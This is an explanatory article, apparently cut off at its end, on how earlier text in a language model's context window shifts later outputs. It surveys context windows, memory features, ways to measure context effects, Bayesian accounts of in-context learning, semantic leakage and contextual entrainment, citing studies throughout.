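# How earlier text in the context window steers a language model's later outputs

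## What does a language model's context contain, and what is a context effect?

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text currently available to the program, which is called the model's context. In a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the context includes the user's latest question, the earlier conversation, instructions from the company or developer, and often notes about the user from previous chats. Any of this can change the reply. Usually people want it to, because the model needs the earlier text to follow a request like "make it shorter". But earlier text can also change a reply when nobody asked for that, as when a chat about a sailing holiday affects a business plan written an hour later.

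The small pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the text into a list of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new integers, and software turns those back into text. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the list and the calculation starts again. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole output Y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given a context C, as a product:

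P(Y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | y₁, C) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, C)

The formula includes the model's own words in the context for its later words. Developers use this with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, so that the model can draw on the intermediate steps when it writes the answer. Mei and colleagues report that the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model tested is several generations old, and current models often reason this way unprompted.

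### What fills the context window

The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text used in training. Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, which its online lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the model's replies, its chain of thought, images, documents, tool descriptions, and tool results all count toward the limit. Anthropic's older models dropped the reasoning from earlier turns, but its recent ones keep it by default, so reasoning that the user never read can affect an answer several turns later.

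An agent, which is a model that uses tools in a loop, fills its context window much faster. When the model calls a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could do this hundreds of times in a single turn. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the server does not have to store the conversation between requests, and each query includes the history. At turn ten, the model therefore processes turn one again.

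Much of the context is present before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of its coding agent, Claude Code, with illustrative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load at the start, including the system prompt, the project's conventions and the agent's notes from earlier sessions. The user then types a 45-token request to fix a login bug, and the agent reads four source files that add another 6,900 tokens. By that point the user's own words make up well under 1% of the context. The user's terminal shows that the agent opened the files, but not their contents.

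When the context window is nearly full, the software compacts it by having the model summarize the conversation and then replacing the conversation with the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. The summary also keeps claims, right or wrong, without the surrounding text that might have qualified them.

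Through all this the model's weights, the numbers that training set, stay fixed. Talking to a model does not retrain it. So within a conversation, earlier text can influence later text only through the context, whether verbatim or in some condensed form. (Companies may train future models on users' chats, and OpenAI does so with personal accounts unless the user opts out, but that changes a later model and not the next reply.)

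Memory features also work by adding text to the context. In the example from Anthropic's lesson, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation, before the user's first message. The notes are short files that the user can read and edit, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude can also search old chats, and these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

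The feature is meant to work this way; cases where it brings up an old chat without the user asking need separate treatment. For measurement, it matters that a new chat does not necessarily start with an empty context. The user also cannot always see what the context contains. ChatGPT may list sources under a personalized reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

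### Attention and in-context learning

Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention to move information between parts of the context. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head scores the tokens available to it, converts the scores into weights, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A model has many heads, stacked in layers. According to Anthropic, n tokens have n² pairwise relationships, so a thousand tokens make a million pairs. The model learns how to score tokens during training, and no separate step removes irrelevant text first. A model can learn to give an irrelevant remark very little weight, but in the standard design the weight is never exactly zero.

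Developers put up with this sensitivity to context because it is most of what makes the models useful. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Given "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci" and "goodbye->", a model will supply the French for "goodbye". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this is a narrow case, and that any kind of sequence in which context substantially improves later predictions elicits a form of in-context learning. This includes following an instruction and resolving a pronoun. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. A model could not tell which is meant without using the earlier words. Personalization depends on the same ability. He,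 Pandey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context Steering* that an explanation of Newton's second law should differ for a toddler and a physics professor.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) uses a toy example to argue that this sensitivity arises from training and doesn't have to be built in by hand. Researchers trained a network on sequences of coin tosses, where each sequence came from one of many biased coins. To predict the next toss well, the network had to combine what its weights encoded about the coins in general with the evidence in the context about which coin it was seeing. When the researchers tested such a network on a fair coin, its predictions at first got worse with more context. The network mistook early chance runs of heads or tails for bias, which was a reasonable inference given its training.

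### Defining and measuring a context effect

Let x be a request, c some earlier text and y a possible output. The model gives y the probability p(y | x) when it receives the request alone, and p(y | x, c) when the earlier text comes first. The context effect is the change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c). This definition leaves open whether the change is an improvement, because testing whether an effect is justified requires more than this comparison.

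Where researchers can read the probabilities directly, they can compute the effect without sampling any text. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, subtract logarithms:

Δ = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

In their running example, c is "Paris is part of France." and x is "Which country is Tokyo in?" The earlier sentence raises the probability of "France", although the answer is Japan. For whole sentences, they average over the tokens so that length alone does not make a sentence look improbable.

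A difference between two log probabilities gives only the ratio of the probabilities, which can mislead. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers typically had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 before they were planted in the context, and that planting them could multiply these probabilities by 10 to 100. Hardly any user would notice a hundredfold increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, but a doubling from 30% to 60% would change what a product does. It therefore helps to know both the ratio and the probabilities themselves.

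Many commercial models do not expose the full probabilities, and a long reply can express the same idea in many ways, so the practical method is to run the request many times and count how often a given kind of answer appears. Suppose a user spends half an hour discussing a sailing trip and then asks for a name for a new bakery. The experimenter decides in advance what will count as a nautical name, then runs the bakery request 200 times after the sailing conversation and 200 times as a clean-slate run, meaning the same request without the earlier text. If 58 names (29%) are nautical with the conversation and 14 (7%) are nautical without it, the estimated context effect is 22 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

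The repetition matters because the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. With ten runs on each side, even a threefold difference can easily arise by chance. If one side produced three nautical names and the other produced one, randomly shuffling the twenty answers into two groups of ten would give a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than half the time. Most anecdotes about odd chatbot behaviour compare one reply with one other, which shows next to nothing.

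Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn the shuffling into a general test for free text, where there may be no single feature to count. They sample a batch of outputs from the original prompt and another from the altered one, and use a second model to score how similar in meaning any two outputs are. The effect size is the discrepancy between the similarities within the original batch and the similarities across the two batches. To check whether chance could explain it, they shuffle the outputs between batches many times and count how often the shuffled discrepancy is as large as the real one. The test can only detect differences that affect the similarity score, so a null result doesn't show that the earlier text had no effect.

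Removing the sailing conversation from the baseline also shortens the prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. To isolate the effect of sailing as a subject, an experimenter should add a third condition with an equally long conversation about something else. On a consumer product, the experimenter also has to switch off memory and custom instructions for the baseline run.

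Even a well-measured context effect is only a change in how often an output appears, so nobody can tell from one reply whether the context caused it. In the bakery example, 7% of names were nautical even without the conversation. If the conversation added nautical names and never prevented any, about a quarter of the nautical names that followed it would have appeared anyway.

### Four routes of influence

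The same 22 points could have arisen in several ways. The user might have said earlier, "I want everything I own to have a nautical name," which is an instruction. The user might have mentioned that the bakery will stand on a harbour, which is evidence about what name would suit it. The conversation might contain three earlier shop names, all nautical, which are examples to imitate. Or the sailing talk might have had no bearing on the bakery and influenced the name just by being in the context. Counting outputs can't distinguish these possibilities, so the experimenter has to vary the earlier text, for instance by saying that the bakery is inland.

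Instructions work partly through labels. Bolin lists the roles that OpenAI's software assigns to items in the prompt, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. An item's label indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the label is itself part of the context, and the model follows the ranking only as well as it has learned to.

Evidence and examples are hard to separate, because an example is also evidence of what the user wants. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist. The model's own answers barely moved at first, then swung quickly toward the persona, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. The researchers explain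 this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, in which the odds that the persona applies equal the initial odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A hypothetical case shows why the swing is sudden. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, the probability is 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. In the fitted formula, later examples count for less than earlier ones, so the change is more gradual. The formula predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. It describes how the examples add up, but not whether someone else's answers are a good reason for the model to adopt a persona.

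Unlike the other routes, mere presence can affect the output even when the text means nothing. Niu and colleagues put a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, and "Promotion" became a more probable answer. They call this contextual entrainment, the rise in probability of any token that has already appeared in the context, relevant or not. They traced much of the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. Switching those heads off greatly reduced it, which is decent evidence that this route has its own mechanism.

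A single sentence can still affect the output in more than one way. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the Llama model in the same study favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came first, the model favoured "Spanish". The added sentence has no information about Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer is expected. Going by the study's general finding, it probably also made "Russian" somewhat more likely, even though it gives no reason to expect that answer.

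"Context nudging" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for a context effect that nobody asked for. Researchers use several names for overlapping effects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, describe changes in beliefs. *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* uses "context conditioning" for a heightened sensitivity to small, novel cues, and *Inherited Goal Drift* studies agents that stray from their original objective. The word "nudge" has an older meaning in the study of human choice, which Cherep (2026) uses in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*. In that sense, a nudge is a feature of how options are presented, such as a default or a highlighted item. A default in a web form that an agent reads would fit both meanings, but the looser one would also include a stray remark about sailing.

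## When is an effect of earlier text good reasoning, and when is it not?

Whether the 22-point rise in nautical bakery names was a mistake depends on how much the sailing talk revealed about the name the user wanted. Four tests can help decide this, but each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Four tests

The simplest test is relevance. If the earlier text c contains no information about the right answer to the request x, any effect of c on the output is an error. This test works well when the experimenter knows that c is uninformative, for instance because a random number generator picked it. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to judge what is relevant, and people disagree. A note that the user is vegetarian seems irrelevant to a question about train times, but it might matter if the journey includes a two-hour wait at lunchtime.

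When c does carry information, the shift should match the strength of the evidence. This test can catch a model that overreacts to a weak hint or ignores a strong one. It only works if someone knows how strong the evidence is, and for most requests nobody has measured that.

The correction test checks whether c still affects the output after the model learns that c is false or irrelevant. If a user says that a flight leaves at six and then corrects this to nine, the plan should no longer allow for a six o'clock departure. Models sometimes repeat a mistake even after a correction, which seems to be a clear failure. A leftover effect isn't always an error, though, because a false statement can still be informative. For example, a user who names the wrong medicine and then withdraws the name has still revealed something about the illness. A model can also pass this test even if it overreacted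 to c before the correction.

Under the disclosure test, an influence is acceptable if the model could cite c as its reason. "I suggested a trail because you mentioned hiking" makes sense to a user, but "I estimated a higher price because your order number was large" does not. But a fluent model can find an acceptable reason for almost any answer, and that reason may not be what produced it. Some legitimate influences are also hard to put into words, such as the formality a model picks up from a user's messages.

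### How large a shift does the evidence justify?

Suppose that 30% of people who ask an assistant for weekend plans want an outdoor plan, and that 60% of those who mentioned hiking earlier in the conversation do. Given only these figures and a user's mention of hiking, a model should raise its probability that the user wants an outdoor plan from 30% to 60%. Raising it to 90% would be an overreaction, and leaving it at 30% would ignore relevant information.

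By Bayes' rule, the remark multiplies the odds that the user wants an outdoor plan by 3.5, from 3 to 7 up to 3 to 2. This is because users who want an outdoor plan mention hiking 3.5 times as often as the rest. If 10% of all these users mention hiking, then 20% of those who want an outdoor plan do, compared with about 5.7% of the rest. If both groups mentioned hiking equally often, the remark would provide no evidence about which plan the user wants, however much the user said about hiking.

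Now suppose the user mentions hiking and then asks for 17 × 24. The answer is 408 whether or not the user hikes, so the mention of hiking should not change the model's answer, and even a one-point drop in accuracy is an error.

Relevance also depends on what the model can work out for itself. If the earlier text contains a colleague's answer of 398 to a multiplication problem whose correct answer is 408, a model that can multiply should still answer 408. But for a difficult integral that the model gets right only half the time, a competent colleague's answer would be evidence, and moving toward it would be reasonable even if the colleague turned out to be wrong.

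Counting outputs is a poor way to apply the proportion test, because an assistant that must propose one plan has to choose indoor or outdoor even when it is unsure. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should always choose the kind the user more likely wants, which is indoor when the probability of wanting outdoor is 30% and outdoor when it is 60%. Over 200 runs, the share of outdoor plans would go from 0% to 100% on evidence that justified a 30-point change in belief. A model that proposed an outdoor plan in 60% of the runs would look better proportioned, but it would match the user's wishes only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for always choosing outdoor.

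Conversely, evidence that raises a probability from 5% to 45% is much stronger than the hiking remark, yet it leaves the best single answer unchanged. Output frequencies are therefore not beliefs, and an experimenter has to measure beliefs some other way. One option is to ask the model for a probability, though the stated probability is also an output and may be badly calibrated.

### The martingale property

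Some bad updating is detectable without knowing the right answer or the strength of the evidence. Before the model learns whether a user mentioned hiking, its probability for an outdoor plan is 30%. For the 10% of users who mention hiking, it rises to 60%. For the other 90%, it falls to about 26.7%, because not mentioning hiking is weak evidence against an outdoor plan. The average across all users is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 26.7%, which is again 30%.

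Rational updating always balances out like this. A reasoner can expect to change its mind, but if it expected to be at 40% after the next message, it should be at 40% already. The martingale property is the rule that a rational reasoner's next change of belief cannot be predicted from the current belief alone. If b_prior is the current probability and Δb the change, then for every p:

E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0

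He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this rule to study how a model's view changes while it reasons. They had models write out a chain of thought, and a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps and estimated the probability of a "yes" after each one. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

where ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. A positive score means that a model leaning toward yes tends to lean further toward yes, and a model leaning toward no tends to lean further toward no. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

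Suppose a model answers two batches of questions, starting at 20% and ending at an average of 15% in the first, and starting at 80% and ending at an average of 85% in the second. The changes are −0.05 and +0.05 and the starting points are 0.6 apart, so the slope of change against starting point is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. A rational reasoner might end at 5% or 60% on individual questions, but the batch averages would stay at 20% and 80%.

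The questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments), and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three different system prompts. With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of domain, model and prompt scored above zero. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. Telling the models to be critical of their prior opinions made almost no difference. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

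The three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review, under a prompt that instructed the model to argue only for its existing belief. This is odd because the score is meant to measure entrenchment, which such a prompt should increase.

In forecasting, setups with higher Martingale Scores also tended to be less accurate. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one that was worse. He et al. call the link causal. They controlled for model, prompt, domain and reasoning method, but each data point is a whole experimental setup, so something else may have made some setups both more entrenched and less accurate. They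 did not establish the link for paper review, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions.

The score is of limited use for studying context effects in general. It measures whether the model's first view predicts where the reasoning goes next, so it would miss a hiking remark that had already distorted the first view. It also misses uniform drift. If every probability rises by 10 points, the slope is zero, even though the rise is predictable.

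Noise in the measured prior distorts the slope too. Because Δb is the later belief minus the earlier one, a judge who accidentally rates the starting belief too high also makes the change look too low. If the errors are independent, a perfectly rational reasoner gets an expected slope of

−Var(error) / (Var(true prior) + Var(error))

which is −0.25 when a quarter of the variance in the measured priors is error. That much noise is plausible, since the ratings of other judges, human and machine, correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. Random error would therefore tend to hide entrenchment, which counts in favour of the finding. Systematic error could create it, though. If the early steps of a chain of thought hedge and the later ones don't, so that the judge places every starting belief 10% closer to even odds than it really is, a rational reasoner would score +0.11. That is about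 the average on r/ChangeMyView.

### The case for treating earlier text as evidence

All of this assumes that we can tell how much evidence earlier text contains. Research on human conversation suggests that it usually contains more than experimenters think.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described conversation as a cooperative effort with maxims that people expect each other to follow. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". For example, someone mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book. In another of Grice's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in *Paul Grice*, one person is low on gas and another mentions a station around the corner. The driver can infer that the station is probably open, because the remark would otherwise be pointless.

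Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, argues that this expectation explains part of what psychologists have taken for bias. In a classic experiment, participants read about a man from a group of engineers and lawyers who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. They largely ignored the share of engineers in the group. Schwarz and three co-authors ran a version in which engineers made up 30%. Participants who thought a psychologist had written the description put the probability at 76%, while those who thought a computer had drawn the same sentences at random put it at 40%. Much of the description's influence therefore came from the belief that somebody had chosen to include it.

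The same account explains part of anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. Experimenters often ask whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, which suggests that the number is a sensible guess. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told participants the shop price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price was $30, the average estimate was $8.20 lower, and when it was $29.75, the average estimate was $4.70 lower. The extra precision made no significant difference when participants were told that a computer had calculated the price as an average across shops.

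The choice between two equivalent descriptions can be informative. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie dispute psychologists' long-standing view that this is irrational. They build on experiments in which McKenzie and Nelson found that speakers tend to name whichever attribute is above its usual or starting level, and that listeners can infer that level from the wording. In one of Sher and McKenzie's studies, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the outcome in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. A doctor who speaks of mortality may therefore be hinting that the rate is high for this kind of treatment. If speakers use a phrase more often when some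 condition holds, hearing the phrase raises the probability of the condition, and a rational listener should react to the phrase.

Language models learn from text that people wrote with these expectations, and their users write with them too. Someone who talks about hiking before asking for weekend plans has usually revealed something about their tastes, and the same may be true of someone who mentions sailing before asking for bakery names. A model that ignored everything the user did not explicitly tie to the request would miss much of what people mean. On this view, an experimenter who plants an irrelevant remark is exploiting a convention that the model has good reason to rely on. Schwarz makes the same criticism of studies of people in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* (2004), and argues that such experiments lead researchers to overestimate how common errors are in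 natural settings.

This is a good argument, but Grice himself said that his maxim left open questions he found "exceedingly difficult", including how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. A user who has finished with the sailing holiday and wants a business plan has changed the subject, often without saying so. When software inserts an old note into a new chat, no speaker has chosen to mention it at that point, so the note is closer to the description that the computer drew at random than to the one from the psychologist.

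The argument also can't justify the effects of random text, such as the word "Promotion" that Niu and colleagues put before a question about a mango's colour. Even a listener who didn't know the word was random, and assumed it had some point, would have no reason to think it names a colour. A random number is a harder case, because it can look like a plausible answer. The experimenter can address this by telling the model where the number came from. If the number still affects the answer, trust in the speaker can't be the reason.

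Zhang and Schwarz acknowledge that anchors can influence people's estimates even when nothing links the anchors to the question, although the effect is smaller. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler propose an explanation that doesn't depend on a speaker's intentions. Comparing a quantity with the anchor brings certain information to mind, and that information is still more accessible when people make their own estimate. Both processes could occur in a single experiment, and they are difficult to separate. In the engineer study, the estimate in the computer condition was still 10 points above the 30% share of engineers. That could be leftover bias or sound reasoning, since a taste for mathematical puzzles is presumably somewhat more common among engineers.

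### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

If models updated on their context as Bayes' rule requires, they would pass the proportion test automatically. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns in training to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Each document has a hidden concept θ, roughly its subject and format, that keeps it coherent over long stretches. The model weighs the possible concepts by how well they fit the context and averages their predictions:

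p(y | context) = Σ_θ p(y | θ, context) · p(θ | context)

The researchers generated an artificial dataset with this structure and trained two kinds of network on it, and both became able to learn from examples in a prompt. The theory fits well with the conversational argument because it traces sensitivity to context to the coherence of what people write.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concluded in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their martingale test differs from the Martingale Score and applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin. After 50 real flips, a Bayesian gives the same probability of heads to flip 51 as to flip 150, because imagining the flips in between adds no information. The researchers showed models 50 flips and let them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models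 stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models drifted more often over 100 generated flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even on fairly short runs. The researchers call the drift "introspective hallucinations" because a model changes its predictions by reading its own output.

How much this matters depends partly on the length of the run. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The researchers recognized this problem and kept most of their tests short. They also suggest the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3. These models are years old, and current assistants may do better or worse.

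Later work gives the Bayesian account more support, at least where researchers control the training data. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer (the design behind most language models) learned artificial regression problems, and its gap from the ideal Bayesian predictor nearly disappeared after three or four examples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which suitably trained transformers often came close to standard Bayesian methods on both real and synthetic data. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points to departures from Bayes' rule on kinds of function not seen in training, and warns that a low average error does not establish Bayesian behaviour.

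The evidence is more mixed for general-purpose language models. Bigelow and colleagues successfully used a Bayesian formula to predict Llama's shift toward a persona. But He and colleagues cite work by Qiu and others in which models talking with a user over several rounds did not update their estimates of the user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires. This multi-round task is closer to what an assistant does when, for example, it plans someone's weekend.

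The disagreement is partly about what the model should have beliefs about. Falck and colleagues test predictions about a coin, while the theory of Xie and colleagues concerns the document the model is continuing. Suppose a transcript contains three wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A good predictor of text should expect a fourth, because someone who has made three mistakes is likely to make another. That prediction doesn't help a user who wants to know what 17 × 24 is. A model could therefore reason perfectly about how the text is likely to continue and still fail the relevance test on the question the user asked.

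## Why can one irrelevant word or number shift an answer?

A model trained to continue coherent text learns to treat almost every word as a clue to what comes next, including some that are irrelevant. When Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", the model added "school bus driver". A prompt about a man who liked koalas produced "eucalyptus leaves" as his favourite food. These are examples of semantic leakage, in which ideas associated with an irrelevant word in the prompt appear in the output.

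Some leaks come from a meaning that the prompt didn't use. In one example, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays home because she hurt part of her body. GPT-4o chose her ankle as the injured part, which is related to the literal meaning of "feet" and not to the idiom.

To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing a concept such as "koalas" and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out, such as "His favorite food is". They ran the prompts ten times at each of four temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). Software then scored how close in meaning each output was to the concept. Every pair of outputs gets a score:

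- 1 if the output with the concept in the prompt is closer to the concept than the control output is
- 0.5 if they are equally close
- 0 if the control output is closer

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the concept had no influence, both outputs would come from the same distribution and each would be closer to the concept half the time, so the Leak-Rate expected by chance is 50%.

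All 13 models, from OpenAI's GPT family and Meta's Llama family, scored above the 50% Leak-Rate expected from a model with no leakage. On one of the three similarity measures, the scores ranged from 66.8% to 78.1%, with GPT-4o at 76.9%. If each output either leaks outright or falls on one side or the other by chance, GPT-4o's score corresponds to leakage in about 54% of cases. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared outputs from the largest Llama 3 model. Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71% to 77% from the software. Part of the gap probably arises because people could answer "neither", which counts as half.

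A more serious weakness is that the Leak-Rate records which output is closer to the concept, but not how much closer or whether the connection is reasonable. When a prompt described a music lover whose nephew was accused of something, GPT-4o had the nephew stealing her prized vinyl collection. A novelist might well do the same, since readers expect a detail to matter. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than natural text would contain, but the Leak-Rate compares a model's outputs only with each other, not with what people would write.

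The study also compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. In all five Llama pairs, and on all three similarity measures, the instruction-tuned version leaked more, although one pair was nearly level. The largest increase on the first measure was from 69.6% to 78.1%. The researchers suspect that leaky completions seem more informative than generic ones and that the further training rewards this. They did not test the idea, but "school bus driver" does look more like an attempt to answer than "teacher" would. Leakage in the Llama models was also highest at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the most probable token, so the leak often comes from the model's most probable output rather than from random sampling.

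Leakage also shows up in ordinary requests. When GPT-4o wrote a story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a seaside town with shells, crabs and dolphins. When asked for a recipe to use with a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. The percentages come from 2023 and 2024 models and may not hold for current ones, but the test would be easy to repeat.

The mood of an irrelevant sentence can also carry over into a model's output. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put a positive, neutral or negative sentence in front of 60 short openings. After "She received an angry phone call", a small Llama model continued "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about her husband's past. After a sentence about checking the time, it continued the same opening with a faint message. They call this expression leakage and count a case when a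 sentiment classifier finds more of the planted mood in the output than in the control output. Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones from the same family, although none had more than 8 billion parameters. Köprü and colleagues also cite work by Smilga, who found that smaller models generally showed less semantic leakage, so scale may affect the leakage of mood and meaning in opposite ways.

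### Contextual entrainment

Semantic leakage depends on an association, such as the one between yellow and school buses. Contextual entrainment needs no association at all, because a word becomes more probable just by having appeared in the context. To show this, Niu and colleagues put four kinds of context in front of questions such as the one about the colour of a mango's flesh:

| Context | Example | Planted word |
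|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The researchers then compared the planted word's logit with and without the context. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. In all five models tested, the planted words scored higher when they had appeared in the context.

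The researchers also gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "Greece is located on the continent of". With no other text in the prompt, the model reliably gave the right answer. Putting "Japan is in Asia" in front made "Asia" more probable. A sentence about Asia's size and population had a similar effect despite its different form, and so did the single word "Asia". This suggests that the model wasn't just copying the form of "Japan is in Asia".

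Meaning still affects the strength of the effect. "Japan is in Africa" raises the score of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the score of "Asia". "Africa" also ends up with a higher score after the false statement than "Asia" does after the true one, so a lower starting score doesn't fully explain the larger increase. This matters for any system that reads web pages, because a false claim about one thing can distort answers about another.

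Irrelevant and random text slightly lowered the correct answer's score in every model except the instruction-tuned one. Related text could raise the score, as the sentence about Russian did for the question about Argentina. Whether a text is distracting therefore depends on the question.

A large rise in the planted word's probability may also leave the answer unchanged. On questions about capital cities, the correct capital's logit was on average 10.76 above the planted word's without the context and 7.69 above it with the context. The planted word therefore went from being about 1/47,000 as probable as the right answer to about 1/2,200, a 21-fold rise. Its average rank among all tokens in the vocabulary rose from about 1,757th to 37th, but the right answer stayed first throughout. Entrainment is a danger mainly when no answer is much more probable than the others.

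#### Entrainment heads and induction heads

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a small set of heads whose removal would lower the planted word's score relative to the correct answer's. For capital cities, they found 36 such heads. In one example, the prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow, then asked about Nigeria's capital. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, they ranked 53rd and 68th.

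Switching off the heads found by the search also worked on questions that weren't used to find them, where the planted word's average rank fell from about 37th to about 1,290th. This is better evidence than the results on the search's own questions, where some success was bound to occur. With the heads off, the model lost no more than about three percentage points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. However, each type of fact needed a different set of heads, from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products.

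Entrainment heads differ from induction heads, which researchers had identified several years earlier. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If a text contains the nonsense sequence "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the head makes "struction" the likely next token. Entrainment doesn't require this repetition. It occurs in the mango question even though nothing there repeats the words that came before "Promotion". Meaning also has little effect on induction, whereas entrainment is stronger for false statements. Developers could not simply remove induction heads, because they help models learn from examples in the context.

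#### From words to sentences

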